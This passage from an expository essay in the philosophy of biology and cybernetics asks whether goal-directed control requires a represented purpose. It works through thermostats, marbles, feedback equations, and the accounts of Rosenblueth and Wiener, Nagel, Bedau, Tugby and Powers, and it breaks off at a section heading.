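# Must a Purpose Be Represented to Control an Outcome?

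## What the question asks about stability, control and purpose

Goal-directedness is the apparent tendency of some things to behave for the sake of an outcome. A heart beats to move blood, a bird gathers twigs to build a nest, and a heating system switches on to keep a house warm. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what makes such descriptions true, and biologists, psychologists and engineers now argue about it too. Much of the argument is about whether something must represent the outcome beforehand, as a thought or a written plan does, for the outcome to count as a purpose.

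A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls back and forth a few times, then comes to rest at the bottom. If someone flicks it, it settles there again.

A thermostat set to 20 °C holds a room near that temperature through a winter night. When the air cools below the setting, a sensor closes a switch and the heater runs. When the room has warmed, the switch opens and the heater stops.

Another room has no thermostat. A person there opens the window when the air gets hot and shuts it when they feel a draught, and the room stays comfortable all afternoon.

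In each case, an outcome persists although something pushes against it. Most people would readily say that the person has a purpose, and few would say that the marble does. People disagree about the thermostat, and it is hard to say which fact about it should settle the question.

### The basic terms

A stable outcome is a state that persists or recurs across a range of changes that would otherwise alter it. A disturbance is an influence that would move the outcome if nothing opposed it. An outcome can be stable against one disturbance and not against another. A marble in a bowl returns to its resting spot after a flick, but it settles at a different spot if someone tilts the bowl.

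The heated room has the same feature, though it is harder to see. A heater that ran all night without a thermostat would also bring the room to a steady temperature, because a warmer room loses heat faster, until the losses equal the heater's output. But that temperature would change with the weather. If the heater could keep the room 20 degrees warmer than the outside air, the room would settle at 20 °C on a night when it was 0 °C outside and at 30 °C on a night when it was 10 °C. With the thermostat connected, the room stays near 20 °C on both nights, because the thermostat turns the heater off for part of the milder one. Holding an outcome steady through responses that offset disturbances is called regulation, a term that leaves open whether anything represents a goal.

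A goal is an outcome at which behaviour aims, though how literally to take "aims" is part of the dispute. A function is what a part or a behaviour is for. In ordinary usage, something can have one without the other. A pituitary gland has a function but no goals, while someone finishing a crossword has a goal even if the activity has no function. Not every useful effect is a function, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, last revised February 2026) gives the example of noses, which hold up glasses but do not have that as their biological function. Most accounts of function that the entry surveys also try to allow for malfunction. A thermostat with a jammed switch has malfunctioned because it still has the function of holding the temperature and fails to do so, whereas a marble that sticks halfway down a dirty bowl has not malfunctioned.

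A representation is a state that stands for something, and its content is what it presents as true or as something to bring about. Because it has content, a representation can go wrong. The person at the window may believe that the air outside is cooler when it is hotter, and the wish for a comfortable room goes unfulfilled if the window will not open. A puddle's state also depends closely on the temperature, but a frozen puddle is not mistaken about anything, so dependence alone does not seem to be enough for representation.

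Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, a word easily confused with intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces it to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have intentionality. An intention is one particular state with this property, that of being set on doing something, and it plays a distinctive part in producing action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) even calls the link between intentionality and intending peripheral. The person's belief that it is raining has intentionality but is not an intention, while the resolve to shut the window has intentionality and is an intention. Asking whether a thermostat's setting has intentionality therefore means asking whether the setting is about a temperature, and doesn't require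 supposing that the thermostat has decided on anything.

### Causing an outcome and controlling it

Everything that happens to the marble, the room and the window has causes, but Dennett (2019) denies that causing an outcome is the same as controlling it. If they were the same, the bowl would control the marble and the weather would control the room. His lecture on free will, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, illustrates the difference with ballistic trajectories and remote control.

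A gunner chooses an angle and a charge and fires a shell. Firing the gun is a cause of the shell's landing where it does, and a skilled gunner may have predicted the spot well. But once the shell has left the barrel, the gunner cannot correct for a gust of wind that moves the point of impact. If the same gust pushes a steerable drone off the same path, an operator watching on a screen can see the error and steer back. Both flights have a complete causal history from launch to landing, but only the drone's operator can change the flight as it unfolds, in whichever direction the circumstances require.

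Someone can also control a thing while doing very little to cause what it does. On a windless day the operator may leave the stick alone for a minute because the drone is already on course. The operator is still in control during that minute, because they would have corrected the drone if it had strayed. Control therefore depends partly on what would have happened. It is not obvious that this is enough, since the operator also has a destination for the drone. Some philosophers include such a goal in the definition of control, as Dennett had already done in 1984 by mentioning what the controller wants.

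In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley uses control to distinguish actions from things that merely happen, such as a wink from an eye twitch. Kelley characterizes control by an aim condition, a modal condition (about what is possible or would happen in other circumstances) and an explanatory condition. The drone's operator presumably meets all three. If an autopilot takes over and makes the same corrections, the pattern of responses to wind may be identical, but it remains open whether the autopilot has an aim in the required sense or only a setting.

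### How a goal could do any causing

Suppose someone explains that the heating came on at six so that the room would be warm at seven. The warm room can't have caused the heating to come on, because causes do not come after their effects. The room may never even get warm, since the boiler could break down at half past six, and the heating would still have come on at six. So if the explanation is a good one, something other than the future warm room must have caused the heating to come on.

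This difficulty is old and has damaged the standing of purposes in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleology, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed it among four reasons why talk of purpose remains controversial in biology. His other reasons were that such talk seems to require a special life-force, seems to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attributes the work of a mind where there is no mind.

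Three candidates can stand in for the future state:

- A present representation of the goal may be the cause, as when the person in the stuffy room thinks of cooler air and the thought leads the hand to the window.
- The structure of the system may be the cause, as when sensor, switch and heater are so connected that a cold room sets off heating, whether or not any part of the arrangement stands for a warm one.
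- A history of selection may be the cause, as when hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped the animals that had them to survive and reproduce.

All of these put the cause in the present or the past, so none is better than the others in that respect. But representation is especially well suited to the job because it can be about things that do not exist. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality, Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a person can love Anna Karenina, who is a character in a novel. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, was struck that a thinker must exist but the object of the thought need not. A thought about a warm room can therefore exist and have effects at six, although the warm room itself cannot.

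This solution is hard to apply outside human affairs. If every goal needs a representation, then either hearts and plants have no purposes or something must represent their purposes for them. The second option is open to Mayr's complaint about attributing minds to things that have none. Many philosophers of biology have therefore tried to explain what makes claims about purpose true in terms of structure or selection, without mentioning anything mental.

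The candidates need not compete in every case, because they can answer different questions. One may want to know why the heater is running now, or why the house has a device that runs it at such moments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar division in biology from the 1960s onward, in which feedback mechanisms explained the goal-directed activity of organisms and natural selection explained why organisms had those mechanisms. For the thermostat, an engineer takes the place of natural selection, and the engineer's plan was a representation. So an explanation that begins with the structure of a device may still lead to somebody's represented purpose one step further back, and whether that step counts depends on which question one is asking.

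### Separate questions about stability, control and purpose

"Must a purpose be represented to control an outcome?" contains at least three questions, and people often mistake arguments about one for arguments about another.

The question about stability is whether an outcome can persist through disturbances if nothing represents it. The marble suggests that it can, at least for a narrow range of disturbances. But the marble is little guide to systems that maintain an outcome against many different influences, some of which they have to anticipate. That kind of stability may be impossible without an internal representation of the target or the surroundings.

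The question about control is partly about how to use the word. An engineer will say that a thermostat controls the temperature. A philosopher who defines control as requiring a represented aim must say either that the thermostat represents 20 °C or that it does not control anything. The two may agree on every physical fact about the device. Their disagreement is worth having only if the stricter definition identifies a distinction that matters for explanation, such as the difference between systems that can start pursuing a new outcome and systems that someone has to rebuild first.

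Purpose raises a different question, because a purpose does not require a stable outcome. People try to keep a fire alight in the rain and fail. Inventors have spent years on perpetual-motion machines, which are impossible, so no behaviour could converge on the intended result. In such cases it is natural to look for the purpose in what the person has in mind. But if selection gives the heart its function, then the heart is for something that no heart or animal ever had to represent. Someone who uses "purpose" for both kinds of case will get different answers from different examples, and may mistake the word's ambiguity for a real contradiction.

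### Represented by whom?

The word "represented" is also ambiguous. A purpose may be represented in the regulating system, in the mind of a designer or operator, or only in an observer's description.

The thermostat can be read in all three ways. The resident who turned the dial to 20 had a temperature in mind, and so did the engineer. A visitor who says the thermostat wants the room warmer is describing it in terms of a goal, and might withdraw the remark if pressed. It is much less clear whether the dial's position represents 20 °C for the thermostat itself. If someone scraped off the numerals, the dial would mean less to the resident, but the heater would behave as before. This might show that the numerals were only for people and that the representation, if there is one, lies in the physical setting. Or it might show that the device only ever had a setting, with no representation.

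Even the marble can acquire a purpose in this way, if someone puts it in the bowl to keep it from rolling off the desk. That person represents the marble staying at the bottom, and its staying there serves their purpose, but the marble and bowl are physically identical to a pair that nobody takes an interest in. So the claim that purposes must be represented is fairly weak if a user's thought is enough to satisfy it, and much stronger if the representation has to belong to the thing that produces the outcome.

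Older theories of purpose in nature divide along similar lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato traced the order of the world to a divine craftsman who modelled it on eternal Forms, which puts the represented purpose in a designer. Kant held that the purposes people see in nature are only apparent and come from the limits of human understanding, which puts them in the observer. Aristotle instead located the goal of an organism's development in the organism itself, as a principle of change, and did not think that nature had to deliberate to have ends.

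Philosophers today disagree about which representations are a system's own and which are borrowed. SIUE's *Searle*, teaching notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville on the philosopher John Searle, gives the example of a chess computer that people describe as wanting to capture a bishop. According to the notes, such a simple device has at most derivative intentionality, which depends on the intentionality of its programmers. Functionalists, who identify mental states by the role they play in a system, believe that a computer running a sophisticated enough program would have original intentional states, but Searle rejects this. For anyone who agrees with Searle, more flexible behaviour in a programmed machine does not by itself show that its goals are its own rather than its programmers'.

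Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, draws a related distinction within a single agent's behaviour. Some behaviour has mere functions, which the agent's mind does not represent and which do not regulate what the agent does. Other behaviour has goals in the control-theory sense, which are representations that drive the behaviour. A case between the two is possible, in which behaviour reliably adjusts to reach an outcome that nothing in the agent represents.

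Explicit and implicit goal-directedness are terms from the philosophy of biology. A system is explicitly goal-directed only if it represents the goal state. Implicit goal-directedness is a purely causal notion about how behaviour converges on an outcome under varying conditions, whether or not the system represents that outcome. It differs from evolutionary function because it depends on how the system behaves, not on why the behaviour evolved. Both terms apply to the system itself, so the resident's wish for 20 °C does not make the thermostat's goal explicit. If the thermostat has a goal without representing one, the goal is implicit. But the marble also converges on the bottom of its bowl, so the notion is of little use without a way to distinguish the thermostat's kind of convergence from the marble's.

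## Feedback and the behavioural tests for a goal

Feedback is one way to distinguish the thermostat from the marble in its bowl. The thermostat adjusts the heat in response to the temperature its sensor measures, and the heat in turn changes that temperature. From the 1940s onward, several scientists and philosophers tried to define goals by feedback, or by the pattern of behaviour that feedback tends to produce, so that the definition would not need to mention thoughts or wishes.

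### How a heating loop offsets a disturbance

The thermostat described earlier is either on or off. A heater whose output varies smoothly makes for an easier calculation. Let T be the temperature of the room, T_out the temperature outside, and u the number of degrees by which the heating keeps the room warmer than the outside air. Once the room has settled,

T = T_out + u.

The heater has a set point r, the value at which the system is meant to hold the room, and it produces heat in proportion to the shortfall:

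u = k(r − T).

The number k is the gain, which is how many degrees of heating the system supplies for each degree of shortfall. Putting the second equation into the first gives T + kT = kr + T_out, and therefore

T = (kr + T_out)/(1 + k).

Suppose the set point is 20 °C and the gain is 50. When it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 1005/51, or 19.71 °C. If the outside temperature falls ten degrees to −5 °C, the room settles at 995/51, or 19.51 °C, which is only about a fifth of a degree colder.

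Between those two states, the room starts to lose heat faster than the heater replaces it, so T drops and the shortfall grows from 0.29 to 0.49 degrees. With a gain of 50, this small increase raises the heating from 14.7 to 24.5 degrees, which makes up for nearly all of the change outside. If someone had disconnected the sensor and left the heater at its earlier output, the room would have cooled to 9.7 °C.

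The room never quite reaches 20 °C, because at that temperature there would be no shortfall and this heater would produce no heat. A higher gain narrows the gap but does not close it. Engineers call this negative feedback because the response opposes the change that triggers it. The heater's output falls when the room warms and rises when it cools.

### A spring that obeys the same equation

Now imagine a block on a track between two springs. A stiff spring draws the block toward a position r, and a weak one draws it toward a post at position a, which someone can move. If the stiff spring is k times as stiff as the weak one, the forces on a block at position x balance when

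k(r − x) + (a − x) = 0,

and therefore

x = (kr + a)/(1 + k).

This is the heating equation with different letters. If r is at 20 cm, k is 50 and someone moves the post from 5 cm to −5 cm, the block shifts from 19.71 to 19.51 cm. With thick grease on the track, the block would creep toward its resting place instead of bouncing, and in a simple model its position would follow the same curve over time as the room's temperature.

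So a return to equilibrium cannot by itself show that something has a goal, unless springs have goals. More precise measurements of the behaviour would not help, because they would be the same for the springs and the heating system. Any relevant difference must lie in what produces the behaviour. The heater burns fuel, whereas the springs only return energy that came from the person who moved the post. The heating system also has separate parts for measuring and heating, and cutting the wire between them leaves both in working order, but nobody can separate a spring's pull from its stretch. Most attempts to define goals without mentioning minds rely on one of these differences.

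### Purpose as negative feedback

The best-known early attempt at a behavioural test for a goal is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They proposed to study an object only through its inputs, which are outside events that modify it, and its outputs, which are changes it produces in its surroundings. They called this method behaviouristic and contrasted it with functional analysis, which examines how an object works inside. They defined "behaviour" as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They recognised that this definition was too broad to be useful, since it covers a stone rolling downhill, so they divided behaviour in stages. Each row of the table divides the first of the two classes in the row above.

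| Division | What it depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object itself supplies the energy of its output | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or purposeless | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | Purposeless: a roulette wheel, a clock |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is under way | Feedback: a machine that steers toward a moving light. Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
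| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object responds to where the goal is going to be | Predictive: a cat heading off a running mouse. Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

The first division excludes the springs, since their energy comes from outside. The second division is harder to apply. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" was vague, but they thought voluntary action made the concept of purpose unavoidable. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects that purpose, not which muscles to contract or in what order. They called the purpose of a voluntary act a physiological fact, not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They also argued that experimenters who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had learned so little about voluntary movement because the stimulation triggered the output pathways without triggering a purpose.

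They also did not think that every machine is purposeful. A clock has a designer with a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but its movement does not tend toward any particular final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. They considered a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism intrinsically purposeful. It resembles the steerable drone from Dennett's lecture but needs no operator.

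Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by an error, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final state that an observer interprets as its purpose. This definition avoids the old difficulty about future causes. A heater, for example, is driven by the room's present shortfall in temperature, which exists before the room is warm. They believed that teleology had lost its standing because people had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect, and that scientists had discarded the concept of purpose along with this mistake. A teleological system, as they defined it, can be completely deterministic.

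Their account also covers systems that miss their goals. Consider a heater with a gain of 2 that responds each hour to the temperature an hour earlier. With 5 °C outside and a set point of 20 °C, the room should settle at 15 °C. But if it starts at 14 °C, it goes to 17, then 11, then 23, swinging further each time because every correction arrives late. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that overshoots in this way and compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he or she lifts a glass to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The theory could therefore suggest hypotheses about the brain,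 which counts in its favour whether or not it succeeds as a definition of purpose.

Rosenblueth and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about whether purpose requires feedback. They stated that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, yet their own table includes a class of purposeful behaviour without it. They may have meant that a snake needs signals from the frog before it strikes but not during the strike. It is also unclear how behaviouristic their account is. Their evidence that the strike runs without feedback was that nerve impulses travel too slowly to correct it, which is a fact about the snake's internal workings. An experimenter could, however, test this purely externally by moving the frog once the strike had begun and seeing whether the snake's head followed.

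Mayr denied that feedback makes a process goal-directed. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) explains that Mayr thought feedback often improves the precision with which a process reaches its endpoint. He considered the essential thing to be an evolved program, mainly a genetic one, that starts the process and encodes its goal. Feedback might explain how a salmon stays on course for the stream where it hatched without explaining why it set out. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody judges a process to be goal-directed by inspecting its program, since the program cannot be observed. Okasha finds this unconvincing because he thinks Nagel confuses how people find out that something has a goal with what makes it true that it has one. Anyone who moves from a good behavioural test for goals to a behavioural definition of them risks the same confusion.

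### Taylor's objections and the reply

The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried a criticism of the theory by the philosopher Richard Taylor and a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the original essay's three authors. Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* called the essay highly original and provocative, but he seems to have accepted very little of it. The reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, listed the points he had objected to, including the criteria for purposeful behaviour, the definition of behaviour, the use of the word "correlation" and the idea that a system may reach a final condition.

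The 1943 wording invited such objections. It defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A marble at rest is in a final condition and has a definite spatial relation to its bowl. A clock whose battery dies at midnight reaches a final condition with a definite relation in time to midnight, and it also supplies its own energy. Only the phrase "may be interpreted" could keep the definition from counting the clock's stopping as its goal, but people can interpret almost anything as directed to a goal.

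Rosenblueth and Wiener did not want a designer's intentions to settle whether something has a goal, so they could not exclude the clock on the grounds that its designer did not intend it to stop. According to Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, they pointed out that a weapon could be organised so that it killed innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intention. Such a weapon seems to be directed at the victims, even though its designer planned otherwise.

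In his rejoinder, Taylor remarked that agents do not need to observe their own behaviour to infer their purposes. This is awkward for a behaviouristic theory that began from people's awareness of their own voluntary acts, but it does not refute the theory. People can also tell without looking that their knees are bent, and bent knees are still an arrangement of the legs. Taylor would also need to show that the agent is aware of something other than a state that controls behaviour by its error. He also noted that the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed a virtually identical thesis in 1917, well before anyone spoke of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

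### Plasticity, directive correlation and independence

Later philosophers still wanted to define goals without mentioning minds, but they sought a more exact test. R. B. Braithwaite published one in 1953, based on the range of circumstances in which behaviour ends in the same outcome. He called this range the variancy and counted behaviour as plastic if the variancy contained more than one set of circumstances. Tugby gives the example of a falcon, which will make its way toward prey from wherever someone puts it in a field.

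Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if it compensates for disturbances and so stays on a path to that outcome. His main example was the blood of mammals, which stays about 90% water. When an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. A result can be robust without this kind of persistence. Antifreeze lets a car run in a wide range of temperatures, but it makes no compensating change when the temperature drops.

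Gerd Sommerhoff gave a more elaborate analysis in 1950. He called behaviour "directively correlated" with its circumstances if an earlier condition affects both so that they fit together to produce the outcome, and they would still have fitted together if that condition had been different. When a chicken pecks at a grain, the grain's position affects where the beak must land and, through the chicken's eyes, where it does land. If the grain had been two centimetres to the left, both would have shifted. In the heating loop, the earlier condition is the outside temperature, which affects both how much heat the room loses and how much the heater supplies.

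Sommerhoff imagined a mechanical chicken, convincingly covered in feathers, that always pecked at the same spot. If a grain happened to lie there, a single peck would not show whether the chicken was real or mechanical. Moving the grain would show this, because a real chicken would adjust its aim while the mechanical one would peck at the same spot. Sommerhoff's test therefore concerns what would happen in other circumstances as well as what has happened.

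By these criteria, the pendulum and the marble still count as goal-directed. A pendulum returns to its lowest point from either side, which is plasticity, and a stronger push meets a stronger restoring force, which looks like persistence. Sommerhoff and Nagel therefore added a requirement they called orthogonality, or independence. In Nagel's version, within certain limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. For a pendulum bob of mass m at an angle θ from the vertical, the restoring force along the arc is mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The pendulum fails the requirement, and so is not goal-directed, because the laws of mechanics fix the restoring force once the displacement is given.

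Nagel used the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, to explain the contrast. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which spread further apart as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. If someone unhitches the governor from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature connects the two except through the linkage. In the same way, a room at 18 °C is compatible with any heater output once someone cuts the wire to the sensor.

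Sommerhoff and Nagel defined independence differently, but in both versions the response must not follow from the stimulus in an inevitable, law-like way. There must be a relevant contrast, such as a chicken that ignores the grain or one that always pecks to the left of it. Okasha calls the requirement somewhat obscure, but its purpose of excluding processes that result from simple physical law is clear enough.

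### Pendulums that pass the tests

Whether independence can do this depends on which variables must be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau considers the possible answers and gives a pendulum, or a similar system, as a counterexample to most of them.

If a system passes the test for a goal whenever two independent variables govern it, then a pendulum hanging from a rubber band passes, because its swing depends on both gravity and the air temperature, which changes the band's length. Most real pendulums pass too, since air resistance and other factors vary independently of gravity. Requiring two independent restoring forces instead would exclude the rubber-band pendulum and keep the kidneys and muscles, but a pendulum with a steel bob swinging above a magnet would still pass. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys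 and muscles, each of which responds only to the water in the blood.

Another possible requirement is that the disturbing forces be independent of the restoring forces. This excludes every pendulum discussed so far, but it also excludes every properly working goal-directed system, because there the restoring force matches the disturbance. Nagel replied that the two must be independent apart from the balance the system itself brings about, which is why he described unhitching the governor. Bedau answered that shattering a marble's bowl also stops the restoring force from balancing the disturbance, so that balance too depended on how the system was put together.

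Bedau then considered the remaining suggestion, that the causal connection between disturbance and correction must not be too simple and direct. In response, he described an absurdly complicated pendulum. Its steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. A second pendulum carries the first, a waterfall far away powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the length of the band. He thinks this contraption is no more goal-directed than the simple pendulum.

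He also rejected two responses to the problem. The first is to accept that marbles and pendulums have goals, but then nearly all processes do, and Nagel himself admitted that this would make the concept superfluous. The second is to say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in the outcome, but then organisms would have no goals until people discovered them.

Bedau seems right that complexity is not what matters, but his examples may not defeat every condition on a system's structure. Traffic on the bridge alters the rubber band whatever the bob is doing, so this part of the contraption adds complexity without correcting any error. If someone instead fitted a sensor that measured the bob's displacement and a circuit that adjusted the magnet to cancel that displacement, the pendulum would be a servomechanism, and people might no longer refuse to call it goal-directed.

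The best structural reply is probably to require a separate link between a measured error and the source of the correction. Such a link can be tested by interfering with it. For example, a warm hand on a thermostat's sensor shuts off the heating even in a cold room. This test leaves open whether the sensor has misrepresented the temperature. The marble in the bowl has no separate link to interfere with, because the slope it has climbed is also what pushes it back. The condition would therefore count the thermostat and the governor as goal-directed and exclude the marble, the springs and even the contraption. Bedau would not accept it, as he cites an argument in his other work against any condition of this kind. A defender of the condition must also accept that it excludes any process that reliably reaches its outcome by some other route.

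A related approach defines implicit goal-directedness causally. Its proponent agrees that independence excludes the pendulum but holds that it fails to exclude other spurious cases, and relies instead on a causal structure called coherent dynamical convergence. Whether an animal's behaviour has this structure does not depend on its role in any larger capacity. If it has the structure, biologists can establish what the behaviour is directed at before they know how it evolved or what mechanism produces it.

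### Energy and value

The springs also need no supply of energy, unlike the heater, and some theorists have tried to build on this difference. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2022) treats a goal as an attractor of a system far from equilibrium. An attractor is a state or pattern that a system moves toward from a range of starting points, called its basin of attraction. The system automatically offsets any disturbance that leaves it inside the basin. A marble at the bottom of its bowl is at equilibrium and can stay there forever without a supply of energy, but a heated room returns to the outside temperature once the fuel runs out.

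This excludes the marble for a good reason, but it includes the vortex over a bathtub drain, which lasts only while water keeps flowing through it. Bedau uses the vortex to illustrate something that persists without having any interests. Barandiaran and Rama's stricter account, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, might exclude it. They also describe goals as attractors, though transient ones, and they require that an action begin in relation to its goal, compensate for disturbances along the way and end appropriately, for example in success or abandonment. A vortex has no such ending, but neither does a thermostat, so on this account the most familiar example of feedback may not have a goal.

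Bedau concluded that no such addition would help, because the marble lacks value. A woodpecker's search for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and the governor benefits the engine's users, but the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl need not benefit anything. He tested this with two cases that add a benefit without changing the physics. In one, a creature has a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, which helps it to balance. In the other, people use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. The marble moves as it did before, but it now has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system.

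These cases show that two physically identical marbles can differ in some purposive respect, but they may differ only in function. The creature has the goal of staying upright, and the organ that contributes to that goal may, like the pituitary gland, have only a function. Bedau says only that the organ and the instrument are at least parts of goal-directed systems.

A thermostat that keeps an abandoned house at 20 °C is a harder test for him, because nobody benefits. He allows that a system need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. This presumably covers the thermostat, since the former owners wanted to be warm. It would not cover an identical device that formed by accident. Tugby notes that theorists in Nagel's tradition could still call the accidental device goal-directed, because for them a goal depends on how a system is organised now,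 not on its origin. Most people's intuitions about accidental thermostats are probably too weak to decide between the two views.

### Goals that a system fails to reach

The tests face a different problem when behaviour never reaches its goal. Tugby argues that a theory based on patterns of successful behaviour has trouble identifying what a failing system was directed at. The overshooting machine of 1943 is one example. Another, from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, is a cat that crouches at a mousehole when nothing comes out. Its crouching is as consistent with other goals as with catching a mouse.

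A fault in the heating loop can mislead an observer in the same way. If the sensor reads 3 degrees too high, the heater responds as if the room were that much warmer, and T becomes (k(r − 3) + T_out)/(1 + k). With a set point of 20 °C, a gain of 50 and 5 °C outside, the room settles at 16.76 °C. A working heater with its set point at 17 °C would give the same result in any weather. An observer who watched only the temperature could not tell a faulty system with one goal from a working system with another. Bedau similarly objects that the tests would assign a malfunctioning system the wrong goal.

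Tugby shows that revising the test to consider what would have happened runs into the same trouble as defining dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen under certain conditions. Under the revised test, the cat has the goal of catching a mouse if it would have pursued one persistently and caught it had one appeared. Suppose that the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, although it was waiting for a mouse all along. One could stipulate that the cat keeps the relevant psychological and physical properties for long enough, but outside interference can still prevent success, as when strange shadows cast by the prey make a hunting bird miss.

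Counterfactuals can also lead us to attribute goals that an animal doesn't have. The crouching cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but it was not waiting for cream. Similarly, a bird that aims to kill but consistently only wounds its prey behaves just as if wounding were its goal. Excluding "obstacles" doesn't help much. A complete list of obstacles would never end, and if an obstacle is whatever prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

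Defenders of the tests can stop requiring success in every case. Tugby mentions a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, on which a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Applied to goals, this would let the cat count as hunting mice even if salmon sometimes distracted it. This seems the most promising repair, since real goal-directed systems also work only most of the time and within limits. But defenders would have to specify the relevant cases and the suitable proportion without choosing them to fit a goal they already have in mind. The proposal also doesn't solve the case of the bird that nearly always wounds and hardly ever kills.

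Tugby prefers to reverse the order of explanation. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a real power of certain complex systems, which they have whether or not they exercise it successfully. This power explains the facts about what would have happened. The cat would have caught a mouse, other things being equal, because it was directed at mice. This account gives a failing system a definite goal, but it accepts directedness as a basic feature of the world, which the theorists of feedback had hoped to explain. Tugby also acknowledges that it is not entirely clear how a power could be directed at an impossible goal.

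Another option is that the system contains a representation of its goal, which would make the goal definite even if the system never reached it. The cat would then be waiting for a mouse because something in the cat stands for catching one. Tugby finds this hard to apply to simple systems, because it is difficult to see how they could literally contain representations.

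## Whether a regulator must represent its target or its surroundings

A regulator could represent its target, which is the state it is to bring about, or its surroundings, including whatever disturbs the outcome. It could represent either one without the other, just as a captain may know which port to make for but have no chart. The best-known slogan in this area, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, is about representing the surroundings, but it is easily mistaken for a claim about representing the target.

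In a simple system, the set point is the obvious candidate for a represented target. One theory in psychology also treats human purposes as set points.

### The reference signal as a purpose

In 1960, the engineer William T. Powers and two colleagues published a general feedback theory of human behaviour, now called perceptual control theory. Powers developed it in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter of Gary Cziko's *The Things We Do* (2000), explains the theory by comparing a driver with a car's cruise control.

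A driver reaches 65 miles per hour and presses the cruise control's "set" button. From then on, an electrical signal corresponding to 65 goes to a part called the comparator. A sensor on the wheels sends a second signal corresponding to the car's present speed. The comparator subtracts the second signal from the first, and the difference controls the throttle. At 70 miles per hour the difference is −5, so the engine gets less fuel. Powers called the signal for the desired value the reference signal. In his theory, this signal is the purpose, and it exists before the outcome does.

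A cruise control detects only speed, yet it compensates for hills, headwinds, a trailer or a fouled spark plug. So if it represents anything, it represents its target and the current speed, not the causes it counteracts. It holds the speed steady by varying the car's fuel consumption with every hill. This is why Powers held that organisms control what they perceive and vary their behaviour to do so.

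The car and the driver differ mainly in where their reference signals come from. A person sets the cruise control's reference from outside, but nobody can set a driver's that way, because a driver who sees a lower speed limit may slow down, ignore it or even speed up to annoy a passenger. Powers concluded that an organism's reference signals originate within it. He proposed a hierarchy of loops in which the error in a higher loop sets the reference for a lower one. When a driver is late for a train, the error in a loop for arriving on time raises the reference for speed, and the resulting speed error raises the reference for pressure on the pedal.

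This makes the contrast between machines and organisms less sharp than it seems. The loop that controls pedal pressure receives its reference from outside itself, as the cruise control does. The purpose is internal only because Powers drew the boundary around the whole driver. If evolution fixed the highest references in the hierarchy, even those come from outside the driver.

Researchers can seldom observe a reference signal in a living brain, so Powers devised a test to identify the variable an organism is controlling. The researcher guesses a variable, disturbs it gently and works out how far it would move if nothing opposed the disturbance. If the variable moves much less than that, the researcher checks whether the organism's own actions are responsible and whether the organism can sense the variable.

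One of Powers's demonstrations uses two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter holds one end, and the subject holds the other and has privately decided to keep the knot above a dot on the table. When the experimenter pulls back 10 cm, so does the subject, and an onlooker may think the subject is copying the experimenter's hand. The experimenter can test this by giving the subject a band twice as stiff. A subject copying the hand will still pull back 10 cm, which will move the knot, but a subject controlling the knot will pull back only 5 cm, which will keep it above the dot.

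The test can distinguish purposes that look the same in ordinary conditions. It also measures the reference, which is the value at which the organism holds the variable. But it can't show that a separate signal inside the organism has that value, because a regulator built without such a signal could pass the test.

### A thermostat whose dial is wrong

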